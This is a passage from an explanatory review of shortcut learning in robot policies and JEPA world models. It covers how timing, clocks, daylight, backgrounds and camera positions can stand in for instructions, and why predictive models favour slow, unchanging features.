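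Changing the memory worked better and required no retraining. A program looks for stretches in which the arm returns to an earlier position, nothing else in the scene has changed, and the arm has neither made nor broken contact with anything. It reduces each stretch to a single frame and renumbers the remaining frames, so that the memory advances with events instead of time.

| Successes out of 50 | No interruption | Interrupted | Interrupted, with event-based memory |
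|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, pauses | 41 | 17 | 34 |
| Swinging, pauses | 48 | 10 | 30 |
| Picking, fidgets | 41 | 16 | 33 |
| Swinging, grasping at air | 48 | 13 | 43 |

The program recovered 17 of the 24 episodes lost to pauses on the picking task and 20 of the 38 lost on the swinging task. But the arm can also finish a real repetition where it started, back at a cube it has just released. The program sometimes deleted such repetitions, and the policy then did one too many. In uninterrupted picking episodes, this reduced the published policy's success from 139 to 120 out of 150. The program also gave no significant protection against short random stops, which are probably the most realistic kind of interruption.

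The program relies on information from the simulator, including an exact outline of the robot and the forces on its arm. A real robot would have to estimate both. Ignoring idle time would also be wrong for a robot making tea, which must wait while the leaves steep. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes policies for such tasks whose memory changes with measured time. In one task, the time since a cue could be read from the memory with an average error of 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for the time since the start of the episode. A policy can therefore learn to measure time from the relevant event.

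All of Zhang and An's causal evidence comes from simulation and scripted interruptions, and most of it comes from counting tasks and one family of policies. The regular pace of real demonstrations suggests that real robots could learn the same shortcut, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

### Lights that the policy could have watched

Zhang and An also ran an exploratory experiment with a visible signal. A light blinked between one and five times, and the robot then had to press a button the same number of times. More blinks took longer, and the durations for different counts did not overlap, so a policy could infer the count from elapsed time without seeing the light.

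The policy succeeded in 24 of 50 episodes with the light visible and 23 with it hidden. When every sequence lasted 50 steps regardless of the number of blinks, it succeeded in only 6, and 5 of those were episodes with five blinks, which normally take almost that long. It had apparently learned to use the duration and ignore the light. This evidence is only suggestive, because the success rate was below the 60 per cent Zhang and An had set in advance as the minimum for a proper test.

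In a related task, the robot had to move an object while a timer light was within a target window. It succeeded in all 50 episodes, but in none when the time stamps in its memory were sped up or slowed down. It seems to have taken its timing from the stamps rather than from the light.

### Wall clocks and daylight

A wall clock gives a robot different information from a time stamp in its memory. If demonstrations start at all hours, the robot can't tell how far it has got from a clock showing 10:42 unless it also remembers when it started. If tasks have regular hours, as with the mugs in the kitchen, it can tell which task is due. A kitchen timer started with each demonstration would be more like the time stamps, because it tracks elapsed time.

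The policy would also have to read the clock. Many vision networks shrink images to 224 by 224 pixels, so a clock one twentieth as wide as the image would be about 11 pixels across. That is probably too small to read the minutes, though a network might still distinguish a few positions of the hands. Large digits or a printed timestamp would be easier to read.

Daylight fills much more of the image. In *What Time Tells Us?*, Lin, Hu and Jiao (2025) trained a network on about 118,000 social media photographs to estimate the time of day. It chose the correct hour for 20.6 per cent of new photographs, compared with about 4 per cent for random guessing, and its average error was 172 minutes. On images from 53 fixed surveillance cameras not seen in training, it chose the correct hour 13.6 per cent of the time, with an average error of 188 minutes.

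Many of the mistakes arise because the light is similar at different hours, such as sunrise and sunset. *GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) explains that brightness, colour and shadows indicate the hour outdoors, but that which hour they indicate depends on the place and season. *GTPred* (2026) calls the problem relatively underexplored.

A robot in one kitchen faces an easier problem than these networks because it always sees the same window and may only need to tell morning from afternoon. The low accuracy on unfamiliar cameras is therefore weak evidence of what a policy could learn from hundreds of recordings in a single room. But curtains, lamps and automatic exposure can all weaken the signal indoors.

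Ordinary footage also links the time of day to what people are doing. Lin and colleagues classified scenes in film clips with 57.0 per cent accuracy using their network's features, compared with 39.7 per cent using the general image features they had started from. They attribute the improvement partly to some scenes being typical of certain hours, although their features also varied less from frame to frame, which may have helped. Household recordings could contain the same link if people cook, wash up and tidy at regular times.

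Two searches of research preprints, one for visible clocks, timers and displays and one for daylight, found no robot policy that relied on such a signal to choose its actions. The searches did not cover news or company reports, and few experimenters seem to have looked for the effect.

The closest experiment on daylight, *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), tested only whether policies could work in dim light. It compared four policies on a real arm at average light levels of 519 and 45 lux, and none gained or lost more than one success in ten. With so few trials, it could have missed a large effect on any single policy. The light on the workspace generally rose during each morning of testing, which illustrates how a correlation could arise. If a laboratory recorded one task at nine and another at noon, task and time of day would be correlated in its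 data.

Researchers could test this directly by recording one task only in the morning and another only in the afternoon, then asking the robot to do each at the other time of day. To separate the effect of the clock from that of daylight, they could move the clock's hands while keeping the lighting fixed, then change the lighting while keeping the hands fixed.

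## How can a fixed background or camera position give away the task?

The evidence that rooms and camera positions can mislead robots is much stronger than the evidence on wall clocks and daylight. Xing and colleagues tested three general-purpose policies in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates scenes from two datasets of robot recordings, Bridge and RT-1. They instructed the policies to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from Bridge, but all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task that occurs only in RT-1.

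The policies had been trained on both collections, so the spoon task was in their training data. Xing and colleagues argue that the policies relied on the scene's appearance and did not use the instruction. The scene resembled the RT-1 recordings, in which the robot picks up coke cans.

### A room for every few tasks

All three policies had learned from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot recordings when Xing and colleagues wrote. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with 22 kinds of robot and more than a million episodes. Each laboratory had chosen its own tasks and filmed them with its own cameras in its own rooms. O'Neill and colleagues trained policies on one camera view from each dataset, but noted that camera positions still varied substantially between datasets. The view can therefore identify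 the laboratory, much as the metal token on an X-ray identified the hospital.

Xing and colleagues measured how varied each of these sub-datasets is and how far apart they are. Pretrained vision networks turned the first image of every episode into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two images x and x′ is then

s(x, x′) = exp(−t ‖x − x′‖²)

which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as they grow different. The constant t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. From this come two measures:

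diversity = 1 / (average similarity of two images from the same sub-dataset)

disparity = 1 / (average similarity of two images from different sub-datasets)

Diversity is roughly a count of distinct scenes. If a sub-dataset had k equally common scenes that looked nothing alike, and all images of each scene were identical, two random images would match with probability 1/k, so the diversity would be about k.

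Twenty-seven sub-datasets that developers often use for training were far less diverse than ordinary image collections such as ImageNet and COCO. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed to include varied scenes, was less diverse than these collections by several orders of magnitude.

The disparity result depends on t. When t is small, even loosely similar images count, and the robot sub-datasets are closer together than the image collections because nearly all of them show an indoor tabletop. When t is large, only near-matches count, and the robot sub-datasets are further apart because an image from one laboratory rarely has a near-match in another. The data therefore form separate clumps, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation.

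The instructions hardly overlap either. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, so a policy that recognises the room can rule out nearly all the other tasks.

### How much the view reveals

To put a number on this, Xing and colleagues used entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely tasks has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four has 2 bits. Here u is the task and v is the view. Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information I(u, v), also measured in bits, by the average of the two entropies:

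Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The result is 0 when task and view are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Suppose the data consist of two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no views, and that task and view are independent within each. Then

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂)

The subscripts refer to the two sub-datasets, so C is the total entropy within them. Identifying a task in the pooled data takes 1 bit for the sub-dataset plus the average entropy of the tasks inside it, so H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and likewise for H(v). The view identifies which sub-dataset an episode came from but nothing more about the task, so I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit. Substituting these values gives Ī = 2 / (2 + C/2).

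The table's last column shows how often a policy could pick the right task from the view alone, if tasks and views are equally likely.

| In each sub-dataset | C | Ī | Right task from the view alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 view | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 tasks, 2 views | 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 tasks, 4 views | 8 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1 task, 4 views | 4 | 0.5 | 100% |

The view provides the same 1 bit of information in every row. A policy can still tell which laboratory made a recording when each laboratory has more tasks, but that no longer identifies the task, so a policy that ignores the instruction makes errors in training. Even with four tasks per laboratory, though, a policy could use the room to rule out the other laboratory's four tasks, and it might then fail when someone asks for one of them in that room.

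Adding views without adding tasks also lowers Ī, but the view still determines the task completely. Ī falls to 0.5 with four views and one task, the same value as with two of each. A low Ī therefore doesn't guarantee that the shortcut has stopped working. A network may find four views harder to memorise than one, but the formula does not measure that.

Most real datasets overlap a little. For this case Xing and colleagues give an upper bound:

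Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K)

K measures the overlap between the two sub-datasets. For each one, it adds the share of episodes whose task also occurs in the other and the share whose view does, so it runs from 0 to 4. The bound equals the earlier formula when K = 0 and is zero when K = 4, which would mean that the view reveals nothing about the task.

But the bound holds only if the shared tasks and views are equally common in both sub-datasets, a condition that Xing and colleagues do not list. Suppose two laboratories both record the sink and shelf tasks, and both have a white and a tiled wall. The sink task and the white wall each appear in 90 per cent of the first laboratory's episodes and 10 per cent of the second's, independently of each other within each laboratory. The laboratories share both tasks and both walls, so K = 4 and the bound is zero. Yet in the pooled data the wall still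 predicts the task 82 per cent of the time, and Ī is 0.32. The shortcut can therefore remain if laboratories include each other's tasks and walls only rarely.

Xing and colleagues state two other assumptions, and Open X-Embodiment violates both to some degree. The first is that the sub-datasets are equally large, but a few big ones supply a large part of the episodes. The second is that task and view are independent within each sub-dataset, but Xing and colleagues found exceptions. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moving about the laboratory changed the background, and these changes coincided with changes of task, so the background partly indicates when an episode was recorded. Language Table also has distinct clusters, caused by occasional changes in lighting, but these are harmless because they are unrelated to the task.

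### Why the room can win over the words

In these data, the instruction identifies the task more reliably than the room does, so the correlation between room and task does not by itself explain why a policy would ignore the instruction. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks rely on whichever signal varies more. Instructions from different laboratories are fairly similar, since most are about picking up, placing, opening or closing something, while the images differ much more.

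They support this with a linear model, which a small example can illustrate. The instruction is u = +1 or −1, and the right action is the same number. The view is v = +3 or −3 and always has the same sign as u in training. The model outputs w₁u + w₂v. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes w₂ three times as fast as w₁ and stops at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, where the training outputs are exactly right. If the trained model is then given the instruction +1 with the view −3, it outputs 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is close to the action for the other task. Real policies are not linear and usually start from pretrained weights, so the linear model makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

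Experiments without instructions show how little the words can matter in training. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, start from an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | x) ≤ H(ℓ | x)

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and x is the image. If the image already determines the instruction, the right-hand side is zero, so the instruction can't help predict the action.

They then trained a VLA model on images alone and compared it with an ordinary version on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms.

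| Group of LIBERO tasks | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene has a single task, so a high score is no evidence that a policy follows instructions. In Goal, several tasks share one scene, so the model without instructions can't tell which one to do.

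Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison with Bridge and the RT-1 recordings. The image-only model, which received no instructions, reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. It could predict actions partly without relying on a shortcut, since an arm already halfway to a spoon reveals its target. In the SIMPLER simulator, the image-only model almost never succeeded, whereas an ordinary model of the same design averaged 55.2 per cent. The simulator's unfamiliar look was therefore not enough by itself to make a model fail, but the result does not show which visual details the image-only model had relied on.

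### Breaking the link in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested their account by tying the camera angle to the task in LIBERO. The arm had to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl started in one of ten places, such as a drawer or a shelf, and the instruction named the place. One sub-dataset showed some of these places from one range of angles, and the other showed different places from a second range. For the test, they swapped the ranges. They had removed a second bowl from the original scenes, so a policy that looked for the bowl would have passed.

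People watched videos of the trials and scored each one. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly attempted the task that went with the camera angle, 0 if it attempted the correct task, even unsuccessfully, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear. The average score is the degree of shortcut learning.

The experiment tested Diffusion Policy, which takes no instruction, and two VLA models. MiniVLA has fewer than a billion parameters, and π0's developers had already trained it on a large amount of robot data. In all three models, shortcut learning decreased when each sub-dataset covered a wider range of angles or when the two ranges lay closer together. Varying the bowl's position more widely within each sub-dataset also reduced shortcut learning in both VLA models but not in Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to Diffusion Policy's lack of an instruction.

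At the worst settings, every model failed all the swapped trials. As the data improved, the models first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began to succeed. A developer who looked only at success rates would have missed the first improvement. π0's results show that extensive earlier training does not protect a model from learning a shortcut from a small new dataset.

The experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Xing and colleagues chose the angles for each model to capture the point where its behaviour changed. They also widened the two ranges around fixed centres, which brought the edges closer together, so variety within the sub-datasets and distance between them did not vary fully independently.

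Adding camera positions can even do harm if each task gets its own position. In one test, Xing and colleagues trained MiniVLA on ten tasks from two camera positions, with five tasks at each. When they increased the number of positions to ten, one for each task, success on the swapped trials fell to zero. Ī rose from 0.46 to 1 because the view now identified the task exactly, whereas before it had only narrowed the choice to five. A laboratory that moved its camera whenever it began a new task would create the same problem, although its dataset would look more diverse.

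### Two cameras and a real arm

In a test on a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on a plate, filmed from the right. Both bags were always on the table, so only the instruction and the camera position indicated which one to take. They then tested each instruction with the camera on the opposite side.

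They also tried two ways of weakening the link. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. The second used ZeroNVS, an image-generating model, to produce a version of every training image from the other camera's position.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both sides | 0 | 0.75 |
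| With synthetic views from the other side | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object is the more surprising remedy, because the robot still never saw the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. It presumably worked because each view now appeared with two tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to choose between them. If the third object made up half of each sub-dataset, Ī would fall from 1 to 0.4. The synthetic views added the missing combinations to the training data, along with any errors the image generator made.

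Xing and colleagues report ten trials per condition. If that means 20 swapped trials for each model, the two remedies differ by only four successes, which could be chance. The improvement from 4 successes to 15 with the third object is much less likely to be chance. That version also had more real demonstrations, but as with the two kitchen walls, adding only more of the original pairings would not have broken the link.

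Another experiment tied the task to the background as well as the camera. π0 learned to put a banana on a plate in front of the left camera, with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon on a plate in front of the right camera, without the tablecloth. Each demonstration had only one fruit on the table, but the test had both. This time Xing and colleagues edited the objects in the training images. A program cut out the target fruit, filled in the background behind it and pasted the other fruit in its place, then put the original fruit somewhere else as a distraction.

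The swaps reduced the degree of shortcut learning from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm. In SIMPLER, where the training data were 242 successful episodes from the Bridge and RT-1 scenes, they reduced it only from 1.0 to 0.68, and the policy trained on the edited data still mostly did the wrong task. Xing and colleagues simplified the editing in the simulator because it was difficult to cut out objects cleanly across such different scenes. They measured only the shortcut, not whether the arm completed the task.

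### A background that reveals where the camera is

A fixed background can also mislead a robot that has been given its task. To reach for a mug, a policy has to convert a position in the image into an arm movement, and the correct conversion depends on where the camera is. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, found that policies can infer the camera's position from the table and floor if the robot always stands in the same place relative to them.

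Jiang and colleagues built six simulated tasks in two versions and moved the cameras in both. In one version the robot, table and floor kept their positions relative to each other, and in the other these positions varied at random. ACT, a common imitation learning method, did worse on all six tasks in the random version. This may partly be because varied scenes are harder in general. But giving the policy the camera's exact position as an extra input helped most in the random version, where the policy could no longer infer it from the background.

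In this case, there is a good reason the background helps predict the action, as long as nobody moves the table. If the kitchen robot's owner turned the arm slightly on its counter, the wall would still look familiar, but a policy that used the wall to locate the camera would reach in the wrong direction.

A policy trained with a fixed camera can fail simply because the camera moves. In *The Moving Eye* (2026), such a policy succeeded in 85 per cent of trials from the training position but in 43 per cent when the camera moved. The camera position did not give away the task, since no second task was linked to another view. The policy was facing an unfamiliar scene, like the robot trained in a single kitchen and then shown new wallpaper.

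### Which shortcut does a model learn?

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they do not identify the specific correlations that large policies exploit. The RT-1 and Bridge scenes differ in robot, table, background and camera position all at once, and any of these could have led the policies to the coke can. Xing and colleagues also do not rank the possible shortcuts by strength. Their measures of variety mostly concern how the scene looks, because nobody has labelled object positions or ways of grasping across so many datasets. They tried their remedies only on small datasets and did not investigate whether some model designs resist shortcuts better than others.

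Later work has begun to fill the last gap. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO experiment with two tasks, two widely separated camera angles and more VLA models. They also tried a training change they call task scrubbing. An extra classifier learns to predict the task from the image features, while the part of the network that produces those features learns to make the prediction fail. The table gives percentages of the swapped trials, averaged over three training runs.

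| Model | Shortcut, ordinary training | Success, ordinary training | Shortcut, with scrubbing | Success, with scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 | 10 | 0 | 73 |
| MiniVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 0 | 28 | 28 |

All the models trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine whether a shortcut develops. Larger size did not prevent it either. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, yet it did not go to the wrong place in the swapped trials. Without scrubbing, it still failed nine in ten of them because it could not complete the task from the new angle.

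Even after training with scrubbing, a simple classifier could still recover the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues believe that the features kept changing during training, which made the instruction the more dependable signal. The method failed in one of three runs with π0.5, and it lowered that model's success on the original pairings from 66 to 45 per cent. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the scrubbing partly based on success on swapped trials.

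They also tested backgrounds on a real robot, which had to put a cup on the left or the right. In the first version, a purple cup always went left and a green one right. In the second, a blue towel also lay in the background of every demonstration with the purple cup. Without scrubbing, the towel raised the shortcut rate in the swapped trials from 0 to 27.5 per cent for SmolVLA, and from 17.5 to 100 per cent for a variant built on an older vision-language model. These figures come from a single training run per condition, but effects this large are hard to explain by chance alone.

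Other policies respond to the instruction but still go to the wrong place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept a familiar LIBERO scene but asked for a different object in it. Three of six VLA models, including SmolVLA, relied on the scene and went to where its original target had been. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scene. The instruction changed where these three went, but they moved the arm to a remembered position instead of to the object in view.

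In π0.5, the network's attention followed an object that had moved, even when the arm did not. Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct connection between the instruction and the part of the network that produces actions, leaving only the route through the image. The arm then reached for the moved object in 64 of 200 episodes, up from 29. Blocking the route through the image reduced that number to zero. The model was evidently using the image to find the object, but the arm usually went to the remembered position.

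SmolVLA relied on the scene in this experiment but took no shortcut in the one with two camera angles, while π0 did roughly the reverse. The experiments differed in training data and in what changed at test time, so a model that resists one shortcut may still learn another.

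## Why do models that predict the future favour what does not change?

The walls, towels and camera angles in the previous experiments misled policies because each was correlated with a particular task. A background can mislead a world model even when it isn't correlated with any task, because whatever stays the same is easiest to predict.

The problem mainly affects JEPAs, which never have to reproduce the image. A planner built on such a model judges each plan by the latent representation the model predicts it will lead to. If that representation encodes the kitchen wall but not the mug, the planner can't tell a plan that moves the mug from one that leaves it alone.

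### The training loss

A JEPA consists of two networks. The encoder f turns an observation x_t into a latent representation f(x_t), and the predictor g uses that to estimate the next one. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, write the training loss as

L = E ‖g(f(x_t)) − f(x_{t+1})‖² + λ R(f(x_t))

where E is the average over pairs of consecutive observations. The first term is the prediction error. In a robot's world model, the predictor usually receives the robot's action as well.

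If training minimised only the prediction error, the encoder could output the same numbers for every image. The predictor would then always be right, but the representations would be useless. This is called collapse. The second term, R, is meant to prevent it by penalising latent representations that vary too little across the training data. The constant λ sets the weight of R.

Developers use several versions of R. VICReg penalises any number in the latent representation whose standard deviation falls below a threshold, and any correlation between two of the numbers. SIGReg projects the latent representations onto many random directions and penalises projections that don't follow a bell curve. Contrastive methods get a similar effect by requiring the predicted latent representation to be closer to the true next one than to "negatives", which come from other images.

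None of these penalties specifies what the latent representation should contain. In a model that reconstructs pixels, leaving out the mug causes a visible error in the image. A JEPA's encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so both can omit the mug without causing any error.

### An encoder that outputs only the wall

Suppose a team films the arm in four kitchens. The walls are light or dark, the counters are wood or stone, and each kitchen has a different combination. The team cuts the recordings into short clips, with the same number from each kitchen. Suppose also that an encoder outputs two numbers for every frame. The first is +1 for a light wall and −1 for a dark one, and the second is +1 for a wooden counter and −1 for a stone one.

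These two numbers never change within a clip, so a predictor that copies its input makes no error. Across all the clips, each number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so VICReg's variance penalty (with a threshold of 1) and covariance penalty are both zero. The encoder therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, even though its output stays the same whatever the arm does.

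An encoder that outputs the arm's horizontal and vertical position can do worse. Suppose the two positions are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. The best linear prediction that doesn't use the action then has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for each position.

| Encoder's output | Prediction error | Penalty for collapse |
|---|---|---|
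| The same two numbers for every image | 0 | High |
| Wall and counter | 0 | 0 |
| Arm's position | 0.38 | 0 |

If the predictor also receives the action, and the action fully determines the arm's movement, the arm's position becomes perfectly predictable too. The last two encoders then have the same loss, so training does not favour encoding the arm.

Sobal, Jyothir S V and colleagues (2022) made this argument for VICReg and a contrastive loss in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) extended it in *H-JEPA* to every penalty that depends only on the overall distribution of latent representations and ignores their order in time. If the backgrounds are varied enough, an encoder can map them onto whatever distribution the penalty favours, and the predictor can again copy its input. SIGReg is one of these penalties, so it can't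 rule out this solution.

The argument fails if every clip has the same background. An encoder that represents only the wall then gives the same output for every clip, which triggers the penalty for collapse. Filming in a single kitchen left the policy unprepared for new wallpaper, but it protects a world model from this failure in a way that filming in many homes does not.

### Noise that changes and noise that stays

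An early version of the problem appeared with still images. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied a contrastive method that makes two altered copies of each picture and learns to match them. They added a random number to each picture as extra channels alongside red, green and blue, using the same number for both copies. They found that a few bits of this shared information can suppress, or even completely prevent, the learning of other features.

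Ten bits give 1,024 different numbers, enough to tell apart most of the pictures in a batch of 250. The network can match the two copies of a picture by the number alone. The number works like the kitchen wall because it is the same in both copies and differs between pictures.

Sobal and colleagues tested the idea on video. Their 17-frame clips showed a dot that moved by the amount given in each action. The background was either random noise or a photograph, and it either changed in every frame or stayed the same throughout the clip. After training models on a million clips, they trained a probe, a simple readout, to recover the dot's position from the latent representation.

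Sobal and colleagues tuned the JEPAs separately for each type and level of noise. The JEPAs did at least as well as a model that reconstructs the image when the noise changed in every frame, but they still failed when it stayed fixed. The reconstruction model coped with fixed noise up to a fairly high brightness. Changing noise is unpredictable, so a JEPA lowers its error by leaving it out. The difference between changing and fixed noise also matters for whether image augmentation should vary by frame or by clip.

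"The obsessed encoder" (2026), a post by the Enigma Team, reports a similar result for something closer to an overlay. According to Levy and colleagues, a small pattern added to the images took up most of the latent representation when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but the encoder ignored it when it changed with every observation. A watermark that differs between recordings would also stay fixed within each sequence.

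### The score and the ball

Game displays can have the same effect. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained world models on three simple games, including a version of Pong in which the agent moves both bats. In Pong, the ball moves quickly and the score changes slowly. The researchers used multi-layer probes to test which parts of the game each latent representation contained. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

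| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, standard settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

LeWorldModel, a JEPA that uses SIGReg, kept the score in its representation but lost the ball and the bats when run with its standard settings. An agent could use the timer in *Sonic* to tell when to jump, but the score here gave no information about the right action, since the actions were random.

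The output of the untrained network, which had random weights, contained far more information about the ball than that of the trained LeWorldModel, so training had removed information. In a second game, the probe's error for a jumping dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1. A developer who watched only the training loss would have missed this.

Tuning helped a lot in Pong but much less in the other two games. A shortage of space is not an obvious explanation either, because the latent representation had 192 numbers and the state of Pong takes only six, leaving aside speeds. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) also report a failure they call physical representation laziness, which occurs even when the penalty prevents collapse, particularly in fast-changing scenes.

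The same thing can happen with recordings of real robots. Zhang and colleagues trained world models on videos from DROID, in which the scene, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. In all 15 training runs, which used different weights for SIGReg, the trained model's predictions barely depended on the robot's actions. Replacing the true actions with those from another recording changed the predictions by less than 5 per cent. In the runs longer than 50 rounds, less than 2 per cent of the variation in the latent representations occurred within recordings, and the rest was between recordings.

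Favouring slow features can also be useful. H-JEPA stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. In a simulated maze, the higher levels lost the pose of a four-legged robot's legs but kept the robot's position, which is what it needs to find a route. Planning with three levels raised the success rate from 18 to 73 per cent. The bias is harmful when irrelevant slow features displace those the task requires.

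### Why clocks are a hard case

Unlike a wall, a clock changes all the time, but a predictor can learn the rule by which it advances.

Zhang and colleagues divide a scene into a background that stays constant within a clip, a foreground that the agent controls, and distractors that move unpredictably. They prove that the lowest achievable prediction error 𝓔 for an encoder f has a lower limit:

𝓔(f) ≥ ν(f)

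Here the limit ν(f) measures how much the next latent representation could still vary if the whole present scene and the action were known. It is higher for an encoder that includes an unpredictable distractor, and zero for one that outputs only the background or only the position of a clock hand. Zhang and colleagues therefore note that their argument can't distinguish a predictably moving clock or fan from the background.

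A short calculation shows how much of the latent representation one clock could fill. Let θ be the angle of the hand, and suppose all angles are equally common in the data. The encoder outputs

√2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ, √2 cos 3θ, …

Each of these numbers has a standard deviation of 1, and no two are correlated, so the VICReg penalties are zero. If the hand advances by an angle δ between frames, the predictor only has to rotate the first pair of numbers by δ, the second by 2δ, and so on, so the prediction error is also zero, however many numbers there are. SIGReg would need a more complicated encoder, because it also requires the numbers to follow a bell curve in every direction.

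Whether a timer has the same effect depends on when it starts. Sobal and colleagues applied the VICReg penalties separately at each time step. If a timer starts at zero in every clip, all the clips show the same reading at a given step, and an encoder that outputs only the timer counts as collapsed. Readings on wall clocks and printed timestamps differ between clips, and so do timer readings if the developer cuts the clips from different parts of longer recordings.

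These results make it plausible that a clock could dominate what a world model learns, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Karmann and colleagues tested one. In the closest experiment, from *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) trained JEPAs on small images whose striped background moved by a fixed rule, much like a clock. The encoder learned the background and discarded the only part of the image that mattered for the task.

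### When an unpredictable signal stays in the latent representation

The reward depended on a patch three pixels wide in one corner of the image, which was randomly bright or dark in each frame. Its brightness determined which of two actions would earn the reward. A probe recovered the brightness from the JEPA's latent representation with 51 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The probe recovered it every time from a model trained to reconstruct the image.

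Pendharkar enlarged the latent representation from 16 numbers to 1,024, but accuracy rose only from 51 to 56 per cent. In a second environment, where the patch could keep one value throughout, the JEPA retained that value perfectly. The smoke alarm's light in the kitchen is like the random patch, because nobody can predict it but the robot has to respond to it.

However, predictability does not explain everything. In another condition, the agent's own action switched the patch, and the predictor received that action. This made the patch predictable, but the probe recovered it only 51 per cent of the time.

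Levy and colleagues argue that training selects features as a set, so whether a feature stays depends on what else is in the latent representation. Let Y_t(S) be the values at time t of the features in a set S. Among the sets that exactly fill the available space, an ideally trained JEPA represents the one with the greatest

I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S))

which is the information that the set's present values give about its own next values. The proof assumes that the latent representations match their target distribution exactly and that prediction errors follow a bell curve, so it is an idealised account of real training.

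Suppose, for example, that the smoke alarm's light is on or off at random at each moment, and that the arm reaches for the burner one moment after the light is on and otherwise rests. The light and the arm each take one bit to record, and suppose the latent representation has room for two bits.

| Features in the latent representation | Information about their own next values |
|---|---|
| Arm and a random flicker | 0 bits |
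| Arm and alarm light | 1 bit |
| Arm and one feature of the wall | 1 bit |
| Two features of the wall | 2 bits |

Neither the arm nor the light gives any information about its own future. Together they give one bit, because the light's current state determines what the arm does next. If the wall has only two features and the model can store four bits, the best choice is to store the wall, the arm and the light, which together give three bits of information about the future, even though the light itself is unpredictable. But if the wall has four distinct features, they give four bits and leave no room for the arm or the light.

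Levy and colleagues tested this with collages of photographs and a latent representation of only three numbers. In one experiment, each step replaced one of two photographs, and a small coloured light indicated, with varying reliability, which one would be replaced. The light's next colour was always random. As the light became more reliable, probes recovered its colour more accurately from the latent representation.

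Another experiment used two unrelated pairs of photographs and strengthened the link within one pair. The latent representation then contained more information about that pair and less about the other, although nothing about the other had changed. These experiments support the direction of the effects, but they do not show how large the effects are in large models trained on natural video.

This account also fits Pendharkar's random patch, which did not help to predict anything else in the image. It suggests that a model could favour a clock both because the current reading predicts the next one and because, if demonstrations keep a steady pace, the reading also helps to predict where the arm will be.

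Some theoretical work is more favourable to these models. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) ask when a JEPA with SIGReg recovers the true variables behind its observations. Karmann and colleagues note that this theory connects the training loss to slow feature analysis, an older method designed to find the slowest-changing features in a signal.

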